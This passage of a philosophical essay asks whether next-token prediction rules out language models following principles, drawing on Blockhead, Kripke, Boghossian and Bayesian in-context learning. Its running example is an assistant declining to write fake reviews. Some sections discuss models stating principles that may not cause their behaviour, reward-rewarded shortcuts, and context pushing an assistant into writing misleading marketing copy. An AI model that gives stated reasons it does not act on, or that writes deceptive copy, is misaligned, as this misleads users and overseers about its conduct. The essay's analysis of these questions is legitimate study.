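whenever the denominator isn't zero. So anything that writes text has next-token probabilities, whether it is a novelist, a monkey at a typewriter or a pocket calculator.

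Given "347 × 28 =", a program that multiplies exactly can work out 347 × 8 = 2776 and 347 × 20 = 6940, then add them to get 9716. If each digit is one token, the program is also a next-token predictor. It gives "9" a probability of 1 after the equals sign, "7" a probability of 1 after that "9", and so on. Its answer depends on the context and continues it. The third premise therefore implies that the answer does not come from the rules of multiplication, which is false because the program used those rules to compute it.

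The program would still be multiplying if its probabilities were not all 0 or 1. Suppose a fault makes it misprint one digit in a thousand. It then draws its answers at random from a distribution and gets this one right 99.6% of the time, but it still works out each answer by multiplying.

A lookup table can match the program without multiplying anything. Suppose examiners test 1,000 of the 81,000 (900 × 90) ways to multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one. The table stores the answers to those 1,000 prompts and, for any other prompt, returns the answer to the most similar stored one. The table and the program then have identical next-token probabilities on all 1,000 prompts. For example, if the test includes 347 × 28, both return 9716. But for 348 × 28, which is not in the test, the program returns 9744, while the table may well return 9716 again.

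Both systems have the property that the collapse argument relies on, so an examiner can't use it to tell whether an answer came from a general procedure or somebody put it there. The examiner has to try new prompts or look inside the systems.

The complete function from contexts to probabilities does distinguish the two systems, because it covers the new prompts too. This matters for Højer's version because the robustness and pattern readings are about what a model does across many contexts, and so about this function. The fact that a model is only such a function is therefore no objection to either reading. Højer's $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are reasonable measures of robustness, whatever one calls the thing they measure. The mechanism reading depends on more than the function, since two systems could have the same function and different internal workings.

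If someone filled in the table's other 80,000 entries, it would match the program on every problem of that size. They would still differ on larger problems such as 1347 × 28, for which the program returns 37,716. A table for every pair of twenty-digit numbers would need about $8\times10^{39}$ entries. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to anything a judge might say in conversation. Philosophers now call it Blockhead, and most agree that it would not be intelligent, however well it conversed.

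Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating the suspicion that a language model is a Blockhead as a null hypothesis, which researchers should try to refute with evidence. The suspicion has some basis, because neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no general rule to learn. But researchers can also test whether a network does more than memorise. With the SCAN dataset, they train a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then test it on combinations kept out of the training set, which a table of the training examples could not translate. Early networks did poorly, but later ones based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reached good to perfect accuracy, in some cases after changes to the network or its training data.

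Real models needn't resemble either the table or the textbook procedure, as the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic shows.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for denying that a system has some capacity merely because its workings can be described in simpler, less flattering terms. An example is concluding that a system does not reason because what it does can be described as prediction. Pianos produce harmony even though they can be described as hammers striking strings, and brains think even though they can be described as cells firing. The argument about prediction is valid only with the further premise that a system that works by prediction cannot reason.

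That premise is sometimes true. "It is a table with 1,000 entries" is a simple, unflattering description, and it does rule out multiplication in general. But "it predicts the next token" fits capable and incapable systems alike. A defender of the collapse argument could look instead for limits on what transformers can compute, and Højer cites work on such limits. He also accepts a contrary result, that a model that writes out intermediate steps can compute strictly more than the same model answering at once. Each step is added to the context, so the model can apply its fixed function to the problem many times.

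In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why someone who says a model is "really" only predicting tokens wouldn't say that it is really only crunching numbers. Their answer is that developers adjusted the numbers so that the model would predict tokens, which makes prediction part of what the system does. By the same standard, answering questions and giving advice are also part of what it does, because post-training adjusts the predictor for those purposes. They compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but they consider it a toy now because its makers added colours and moulds. They still consider WD-40 a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers designed it to displace water and have hardly changed it since.

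That is a fair reply to the word "just", but it doesn't address the third premise. A lookup table that somebody had refined to give advice would also have the function of giving advice.

Their other, more relevant argument compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the baseball model can name who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s, or why it can't help with whisking an egg. Any useful explanation has to include what each model has learned. Whether that could include a principle depends on the particular model.

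### Making a principle superfluous, or ruling it out

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine arguments that use a model's training or workings to debunk claims about its mind. Some of these arguments are meant to show that a mental description is unnecessary because something simpler already explains the behaviour. Others are meant to rule the description out because the system lacks something the description requires. The third premise of the collapse argument could be the first kind of claim, that we don't need a principle to explain the assistant's refusal, or the second, that a continuation is the wrong kind of thing to have a principle behind it.

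An argument that a mental explanation is superfluous succeeds only if the simpler explanation competes with it, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and is also the better explanation. People rarely think that an account of a woman's neurons competes with the explanation that she reached for the glass because she was thirsty. Likewise, "a refusal was the most probable text" and "it declined because the reviews would mislead buyers" could both be true. A critic who thinks they compete must either explain why models are different or accept that the same reasoning rules out thirst as an explanation of what people do.

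The simpler explanation is better only if the two are otherwise equal. Next-token prediction explains why the shop owner's assistant declined at turn 2, but it would have explained compliance equally well, so it doesn't help predict how the assistant will handle the testimonials at turn 12. The hypothesis that the assistant declines when it sees the word "fake" is much more useful because it does predict what happens at turn 12, and so can be tested against the hypothesis that the assistant has the principle. Grzankowski and colleagues notice that critics tend to derive their predictions from a hypothesis of shallow pattern matching and then attribute them to next-token prediction, which is compatible with both deep and shallow processing.

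*CoT is Not True Reasoning* contains a version of the critique that does make testable predictions. The paper argues that a model may add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying steps it has seen, and that such a model would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar system of symbols because it couldn't derive the rules.

Exclusion arguments, which hold that models lack something a capacity requires, would be more powerful if they worked. In the best-known one, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models can't mean anything by what they write, since their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Such an argument must show both that models lack the ingredient and that the capacity requires it. Grzankowski and colleagues find both hard to show, because a model might learn to represent a reader's state of mind while learning to predict text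 or please human raters, and because theorists disagree about what most mental capacities require. A philosophical account of what it is to follow a rule might supply a requirement for principled reasoning, but the fact that an output is a continuation doesn't.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, use both kinds of argument. They describe models as stochastic at their core, though they appear to reason to the best explanation. They argue that models lack grounded meanings and any check on truth, which would rule out reasoning, and that models have absorbed the form of human explanations, which would make reasoning unnecessary. In their account, people who see smoke infer a fire, while a model writes "fire" because the two words often occur together. But "smoke" also often occurs with "mirrors" and "salmon". A model that chooses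 correctly among all three must be using a good deal more of the context than one word, though how much more is still an open question.

### What training asks for

One might still defend the third premise by arguing that a system trained to predict human text can only imitate it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and types "8633, 89, 97". A predictor reads 8633 first, and has to factor it to give "89" a high probability. If the primes have hundreds of digits, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring their product is extremely hard.

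Yudkowsky argued that the training loss keeps rewarding better computation well beyond what the writers of the text could do, though he didn't expect models to factor such numbers. Similarly, an actress who can guess which mistakes you will make, and makes them when she plays you, is not as error-prone as you are.

Commenters on the post objected that the difficulty of a task doesn't determine what a network trained on it becomes. This seems right, since a limited network may predict most text very well without ever learning to factor anything. The post therefore removes one reason for believing the third premise, that imitation is all prediction requires, but it doesn't show that any given model does more than imitate.

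It also helps less with principles than with arithmetic. A model predicting a scrupulous judge's rulings benefits from working out what her principles imply for a new case, just as a model predicting a corrupt judge's rulings benefits from working out who paid him. A model could do both well, so its ability to compute the consequences of a principle would not show that the principle governs its own answers.

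Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* attributes the whole dispute to a confusion between what a system was optimized to do and how it works. Evolution shaped human beings by selecting for reproduction, but a person doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. The essay describes a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a plain case of next-token prediction because a line break is a token. Researchers found that the model represents numbers, such as the count of characters so far, along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. So at least some continuations come from something like counting and comparing.

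Today's assistants are also trained with rewards. Ideally, this training produces the starting model's distribution with each text reweighted according to its reward. Suppose the starting model completes "347 × 28 =" with 9616 60% of the time, 9716 20% of the time, and other numbers the rest of the time. A program gives a reward of 1 for the right product and 0 for anything else, and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.25. The right answer's weight becomes $0.2\times e^{1/0.25} = 0.2\times e^{4}$, about 10.9, compared with 0.8 for all wrong answers combined. Its probability rises to 93%, and that of 9616 falls to 5%. The trained model now favours 9716 because it is correct, although training on the corpus had made 9616 more likely.

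A post-trained model still predicts a corpus, but only in a trivial sense, because any distribution matches the endless imaginary collection of texts one would get by sampling from it. A calculator likewise predicts the collection of all correct sums. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of the mechanism but not as a complete account. Post-training alters the learned distribution, and in a system with tools the next tokens may form a database query whose result then enters the context. In one example, a model that could query genomics databases scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

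Reward doesn't guarantee a general method, however. A shortcut that reaches the right product earns exactly as much as long multiplication.

### Proofs that nobody had written

If language models can only retrieve, they should fail on problems whose solutions they have never been trained on. Floridi and colleagues discount cases where models outperform people on reasoning tests, because the models may have been trained on many similar examples. They compare the models to a student who has seen enough worked solutions to match a new problem to an old format. But models have also solved problems for which no worked solution existed, including, by November 2026, famous conjectures.

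On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with Claude's help, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

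Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which for a two-by-two grid are $ad-bc$ and $ad+bc$. There are fast methods for computing the determinants of large grids. The theorem is that no method made of additions and multiplications is comparably fast for permanents. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's paper credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that the two companies worked independently. Both proofs have Lean versions.

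Nobody had written these proofs before, so no system could have looked them up. They refute the idea that models only return stored answers, as the 1,000-entry table does. They are also hard to reconcile with the prediction in *CoT is Not True Reasoning* that models will do badly on problems unlike those in their training data.

Approximate retrieval is a looser idea and harder to refute, because it allows models to combine old pieces in new ways. Some results fit it quite well. In late 2025, for example, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem by itself. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the model applied existing techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry in a new way.

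A case from Eindhoven is even harder to call retrieval. Tom Verhoeff had spent a year working with AI models on a 1965 conjecture about running through every arrangement of a row of coloured objects by swapping neighbours. The resulting proof was about 150 pages long. In September 2026 he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start from scratch, without showing it that proof. Within a few hours, according to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), the model came up with two new core ideas, dividing the arrangements into orderly blocks and then connecting the blocks. The new proof is under 30 pages. If this counts as retrieval, so does much of what mathematicians do, and retrieval no longer contrasts with reasoning.

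Kambhampati still holds the hypothesis, but in a softer form. Interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* after an OpenAI model had solved another well-known open problem, on unit distances, in May 2026, he placed the models between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He said the text a model writes before its answer works like mumbling to jog one's memory, because it fills the context with words that make a useful continuation more likely. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues had already warned in *Position* (2025) against reading that text as a record of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

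A checked proof can't settle this disagreement, because Lean verifies the proof, not how the system found it. If a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the proof unaided without a mistake is about 1 in $10^{44}$. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries that step again, the whole proof takes about 10,100 step attempts on average. Lin similarly argues that several earlier systems for mathematical discovery got their new results from search guided by an evaluator, not from the model alone.

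But Lean accepts any valid step, including countless steps that don't advance the proof, so something else in the system has to choose the useful ones. That could be a general grasp of the problem or a vast stock of learned heuristics. The proofs are compatible with both, so they leave the mechanism reading open. They do show that a continuation can follow strict rules over millions of lines, which is more than the third premise suggests.

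Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems even in fields where they can't check the answer. No equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, exists for checking whether a page of sample testimonials will mislead buyers.

### What a stated principle is worth as evidence

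Grzankowski and colleagues allow that one superfluity argument is plausible. Models sometimes produce reports of conscious experience, but their training text is full of such reports, so they would produce them whether or not they had any experiences. The reports are therefore poor evidence of experience.

The same reasoning applies to statements of principle. A model whose training data repeats "fake reviews mislead buyers" many times can write that sentence fluently even if the consideration doesn't affect its verdicts. Floridi and colleagues give an everyday example of an explanation that claims more support than it has. A user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model lists some causes and concludes, "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation", although the user has described only the cold.

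A statement is strong evidence that a model has a principle only if the model would be much less likely to make it without the principle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant with the principle against misleading buyers states it in 95% of its refusals, and one that only reacts to the word "fake" states it in 90%. Someone who starts at even odds and reads the statement should move to about 51% in favour of the principle. Now suppose that the first assistant would decline to write the testimonials 90% of the time, and the second 30%. Seeing a refusal would move the same person from 50% to 75%. The statement would be stronger evidence if it rarely appeared in the training text, because an assistant without the principle would then seldom produce it.

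## Following a rule and merely conforming to it

A shop worker who says that fake reviews mislead buyers probably learned the sentence from other people, much as a language model does. Most of us would still accept that she might refuse to write such reviews because of that principle. Philosophers have argued for decades about what acting on a principle requires, and about how following a rule differs from happening to behave in line with it. They haven't reached a consensus, and several of the conditions they have proposed can't exclude language models without also excluding people.

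### Two grammars of English

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it. In his account, a rule fits behaviour that it correctly describes and guides behaviour that it helps cause. He imagined two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and one modern, that count exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, boys at another learn it from the new one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Quine also required that a person guided by a rule know it and be able to state it. By that standard, hardly any rule of grammar guides native speakers, although both grammars fit what they say.

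The assistant's refusal to write fake reviews fits the principle against misleading buyers. In Quine's sense, the principle guides the assistant only if the assistant can state it and it is among the causes of the refusal. The boys in the Danish schools met both conditions because they acquired their English by learning the rules. A language model may meet only the first, since it may learn to state the principle from one part of its training and to refuse from another. Models easily meet the first condition, which native speakers fail, but it is uncertain whether they meet the second.

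The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in something between fitting and guiding, in which native speakers implicitly have rules in mind that they can't state. On this view, one of the two grammars could be the right one even though both allow the same sentences. Quine asked what observable difference this would make. Speakers' judgments about which sentences are well formed couldn't settle the matter, because the two grammars agree on all of them. Asking speakers which grammar they use wouldn't help either, since linguists had not yet made clear what the question meant. He suggested looking at which transformations and inferences speakers are disposed to accept.

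The intermediate condition makes sense for a simple machine. A calculator can work out 347 × 28 as 347 × 20 + 347 × 8, or as 347 × 30 − 347 × 2, and gets 9716 either way. If an engineer disables subtraction, only a calculator that rounds up and subtracts will go wrong. The calculator can't state its procedure, but there is a fact about which one it uses. Researchers can similarly alter a language model's internals, so Chomsky's idea may be easier to test on models than on the speakers he had in mind.

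### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a doubt that opening up the machine would not remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

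$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, the answer that agrees with your past usage is 5.

The sceptic grants you perfect knowledge of everything you have done and everything in your mind, and asks which of these facts makes it true that you meant plus. If you can't produce one even then, she concludes that no such fact exists. It doesn't help to reply that you learned a general instruction, such as to put two heaps together and count the result. You have also counted only finitely many things, so she can give "count" a similarly deviant reading. If she is right about what you meant in the past, the same holds for what you mean now.

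As Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the problem extends to ordinary words. Let "quislead" mean "mislead" in every conversation the assistant has had so far and "amuse" in every later one. All its refusals so far fit a principle against quisleading buyers as well as they fit one against misleading them. A rule about the word "fake" is a more serious rival to the principle against misleading buyers, and the request for sample testimonials can test it. But no series of tests can eliminate every rival, for the assistant or for an honest shopkeeper, because the sceptic can always define another that differs only in cases nobody has tried.

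### What you would have answered

The natural reply is that you would have said 125 if asked earlier. On this view, to mean plus by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum.

One objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so you have no disposition to add them correctly. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for all the numbers you could manage and gives 5 for the rest. A defender might appeal to what you would say with more memory and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that some sums would require a brain the size of the universe. It is hard to see how facts about you could settle what a creature with such a brain would say.

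The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists systematic errors as a separate problem for the view that a speaker's dispositions fix what she means. Someone who tends to forget to carry is disposed to answer 115 to "68 + 57". On this view, she doesn't mean plus, and 115 is the right answer for the function she means. By the same reasoning, nobody could make a consistent mistake. To call 115 an error, we need a standard other than what she is disposed to say. Kripke said that what you mean bears on what you ought to answer, whereas a disposition bears only on what you will answer. Philosophers still dispute whether meaning creates obligations, but most accept that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect.

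A language model's dispositions are unusually easy to define, because they are its function from contexts to probabilities. Both objections apply to them. The function covers only contexts up to a fixed length, so it can't single out plus for numbers too long to fit. And a model that gives the product of 347 and 28 as 9616 instead of 9716 in one reply out of twenty is disposed to make that error. The sceptic's assumption that all the facts are available is also nearly true here, since developers have a copy of every weight. They could search the whole file without finding anything marked "plus" or "misleading", and a mark would itself need interpreting. A complete map of a person's neurons wouldn't answer the sceptic either, so her argument gives no reason to deny that models follow rules while allowing that people do.

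Kripke's own solution was to stop looking for a fact that settles what someone means. Roughly, he held that we may say someone means plus when her answers agree often enough with those of other people who add. An assistant could meet a similar condition, close to the pattern reading, if its verdicts on misleading text generally matched those of the people it works with.

### Whether a model has our concepts

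Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply an epistemic version of Kripke's problem to proofs written by language models. They argue that we can't trust a model to have settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. A model might use a term correctly in every proof so far and then use it differently from mathematicians in the next. Greater reliability wouldn't remove this possibility, so they conclude that a model's proof can never give properly mathematical justification. They don't think human checkers can solve the problem, because they consider a model's proofs harder to check than a person's. They also argue that translating the proofs into a formal language for a computer to verify can't solve it.

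The Lean proofs of late 2026 make that last claim hard to accept. The result of Lean's check doesn't depend on what concepts the model had. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture, but a statement is far shorter than a proof.

Their worry is stronger where no such checker exists, as with the testimonials. Even there, it depends on some difference between models and people, because any two people have also compared only finitely many cases. One plausible difference is that people share a biology and an upbringing, so they tend to extend a word to new cases in similar ways. A model learns very differently, so its agreement with us on familiar requests is weaker evidence of how it will handle strange ones. Unlike Kripke's problem, this doubt is a matter of degree, and testing the model on strange requests can reduce it.

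### Patterns that training reinforces

A child can't learn her first language by consulting its rules, since she would need a language to understand them. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars therefore looked for a way rules could shape a learner's behaviour without her having them in mind. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of pattern-governed behaviour. The learner need not intend the pattern, because her behaviour comes to have it when something has reinforced her tendency to conform to it and extinguished her tendency to depart from it.

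For example, a child may say "two mice" because adults corrected her when she said "two mouses". She doesn't know any rule about plurals, but her speech conforms to one because the adults know what English speakers ought to say, whereas a falling stone conforms to a law without being taught.

Preference training and reward-based training fit this description closely. If developers score refusals above compliance because they think assistants shouldn't help mislead buyers, that principle helps explain the refusals, through the developers who held it. But training may have reinforced a narrower pattern than they had in mind. If every rewarded refusal answered a request containing the word "fake", the rewards also reinforced a habit of refusing requests that contain it.

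Sellars's account would therefore be a reason to examine the contrasts in the training data. To separate the principle from the keyword, the data could include, for example, approval for writing obviously fake reviews in a satirical novel and disapproval for writing sample testimonials meant to deceive. The network might still learn some other feature that happened to distinguish those examples.

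Sellars expected more of mature speakers than of children. He distinguished rules about how things ought to be, which apply even to clocks, from rules about what someone ought to do, which apply only to those who can grasp them. A slow clock is incorrect, but it can't correct itself on the grounds that it ought to be right. For the assistant, correcting itself in this way would mean rereading its six testimonials, recognising that they break the principle it gave earlier, and withdrawing them for that reason.

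### The Tortoise's notebook

It might seem that an assistant would be following its principle, and not only conforming to it, if it consulted the principle every time. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published a difficulty for this idea in 1895. His Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

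The Tortoise refuses to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write C in his notebook but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he has written down a thousand and one steps and still has several million to go.

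Developers who rely on written instructions are in much the same position as Achilles. Suppose they tell the assistant not to write text that would mislead buyers, and the conversation makes it clear that the testimonials would. If the assistant writes them anyway, the developers can add the instruction "When a rule forbids a text, do not write it." But the network still has to act on that sentence too, and reasoning that the model writes out only adds more sentences. Eventually the network must go from the premises to the conclusion without a further instruction to do so.

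Nobody could consult a rule for every step of their reasoning, so people also have to take some steps without consulting one. We therefore can't deny that a language model is following a rule just because its last step is a transition that training made likely.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

But some transitions between thoughts clearly aren't reasoning. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought directly causes the second, but the man isn't inferring anything. Boghossian thinks this is because the man doesn't meet the taking condition, which says that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that.

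Boghossian limits the condition to reasoning about what to believe, so the relevant inference at turn 2 would be from "these reviews would be invented" and "invented reviews mislead buyers" to "these reviews would mislead buyers". The assistant would have to take the first two thoughts to support the third and believe the third for that reason. Writing "so" between them wouldn't be enough, since the depressive could say "so" as well.

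It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion involves. If it involves a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, it seems to require concepts that children lack, yet children playing hide-and-seek can reason about where a friend is hiding. And if that belief serves as another premise, Carroll's regress begins. Alternatively, a person might take certain premises to be her reasons if and only if she would cite them when asked. Boghossian rejects this because a reason must have helped cause the conclusion, and her readiness to cite it later can't make it a cause. Her answer is at most good evidence that it was one. Likewise, when an assistant readily cites the interests of buyers to explain a refusal, its answer is at most good evidence that those interests helped cause the refusal.

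Boghossian prefers to explain taking as following a rule of inference. Someone whose policy is to answer emails at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it. But to apply the policy, she has to recognise that it covers this email and conclude that she should reply, which is itself an inference. Rule-following and inference therefore each depend on the other. An automatic mechanism below awareness might stop the regress, but he thinks it would leave out what makes reasoning something a person does. He ends by accepting rule-following as basic and does not expect a non-circular analysis of it. This gives researchers little idea what to look for in a brain or a network.

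The main objection to the taking condition is that it demands more than ordinary reasoning involves. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian about the difficulties the condition raises and concludes that we should drop it. Boghossian later conceded that quick, effortless inferences don't seem to involve a state of taking. His example was inferring from last night's rain that the streets are wet, which he had also used to introduce the topic. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) still defended an "intellectualist" account.

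Without the condition, something else must distinguish inference from the depressive's habit. Shea, who favours a position in between, describes Hilary Kornblith's proposal that inferences are more flexible than mere dispositions to pass from one state to another. Someone who infers from the rain that the streets are wet will change her mind on learning that the rain missed her part of town, whereas the depressive's gloomy thought will presumably come whatever else he learns. An assistant would show this flexibility if it declined to write reviews for a product page but agreed when the owner wanted them for a staff exercise in spotting fakes. The robustness reading requires the same flexibility, and both people and models can be tested for it.

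### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that behaving well over a wide range of situations isn't enough for intelligence, which seems to count against treating flexibility as enough. He imagines a conversation machine whose programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine will respond sensibly for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

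Now suppose the programmers have strict views about advertising. In every stored conversation, the machine writes harmless reviews but declines to write any that would mislead buyers, however the judge words the request. For at least an hour, it would pass any robustness test, and the principle would predict its answers perfectly. It would therefore have the principle on the robustness and pattern readings, but not on the mechanism reading, because its verdicts have nothing in common except the search that retrieves them.

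*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. An obvious place to look for failings in that behaviour is a conversation longer than an hour. Block replied to worries about length that programmers could in principle prepare the machine for a conversation of any given length, and that people can't converse for ever either.

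The machine is a much better objection to a definition than to any actual system. Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is by definition a capacity to respond sensibly, so he needed the machine only to be logically possible. He supposed, arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives $(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A network with a trillion weights could store almost none of them, so no language model is a machine of this kind.

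Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as people do, even if their psychology were very different from ours. He ruled out only particular kinds of process. Besides the stored table, he mentioned a computer that works out what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would type what you would type about philosophy, but he thought it would be calculating trajectories rather than doing philosophy.

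This resembles the simulator view, according to which a model computes how a character would continue but doesn't share the character's principles. The resemblance is limited, because Block's computer starts from a complete physical description of someone who already reasons, which a language model lacks. Block also presented his verdict as an opinion that needed more discussion. Anyone who thinks that a detailed enough simulation of reasoning is reasoning will reject that verdict.

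### Which demands separate people from models

No person can be shown to meet the demands that cause the most trouble here. No one has produced a fact that satisfies Kripke's sceptic, and no one could consult a rule for every step of an argument. Boghossian's account gives no way to check whether a person has taken her premises to support her conclusion. A critic who faults language models for failing any of these demands has to explain why people are exempt.

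People do seem to meet some of the other demands. They can sometimes notice why they are drawing a conclusion, and Boghossian is mainly concerned with reasoning that the thinker is, or can become, aware of. Our evidence that other people have this awareness comes partly from what they tell us. A model's statements about its reasons are weaker evidence, just as its reports of conscious experience are. We may therefore not know whether a model is ever aware of its reasons in this sense, even if it behaves impeccably.

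People often meet Quine's causal demand too, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on what they say about themselves. If a manager tells her staff on Monday that invented testimonials count as fake reviews, she can see on Tuesday whether they have stopped writing them, and whether they also turn down an invented endorsement, which she never mentioned. A model might learn to repeat her rule word for word but keep writing invented testimonials, or it might stop writing them and turn down invented endorsements too. Experiments can distinguish these outcomes without first answering Kripke's sceptic.

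## Stated principles as strong priors

Some sceptics accept that a principle can affect what an assistant writes but think it is only a strong prior, meaning a high probability that the model assigns to a behaviour before taking the context into account. In their view, training made the assistant very likely to decline to write fake reviews, and the sentence about misleading buyers merely describes that probability. If they are right, enough contrary context should overcome the principle.

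This claim has an exact statistical form, which predicts how an assistant's verdicts should change as contrary examples accumulate. Researchers have tested such predictions on several models.

### Context as evidence

Language models can learn a task from examples in the context while their weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although ordinary text rarely looks like such a list.

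Their explanation is that most documents have a hidden concept running through them. A short biography, for example, typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the later sentences, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones, and it can use the same ability on the examples in a prompt. If $x$ is the context, $y$ a continuation and $c$ a possible concept, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

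$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

As examples accumulate, $P(c\mid x)$ concentrates on the concept that explains them best. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions then become as accurate as possible. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, that the model has learned its distribution perfectly, and that the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned from examples and did better with more and longer ones.

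To apply the idea to an assistant, let $c$ be the hypothesis that the speaker in this text writes misleading marketing when asked, and $c'$ the hypothesis that the speaker declines. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(c)\,P(x\mid c)}{P(x)},\qquad P(c'\mid x)=\frac{P(c')\,P(x\mid c')}{P(x)}$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

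$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}+\log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the behaviour, which equals the prior log-odds plus the evidence from the context. This evidence measures how much better $c$ explains the context than $c'$ does. If the examples are independent given the hypothesis, each adds its own term. Log-odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$, so zero means even odds.

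Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant writes misleading copy, which is log-odds of about −4.6. Each earlier reply with invented testimonials is four times as likely from an assistant that writes misleading copy as from one that doesn't, so it adds $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, to the log-odds. The probability rises to 4% after one such reply, 14% after two, 39% after three, 72% after four and 91% after five. The log-odds rise in a straight line while the probability follows an S-shaped curve, so an abrupt change in behaviour doesn't require an abrupt change in how the model weighs its context.

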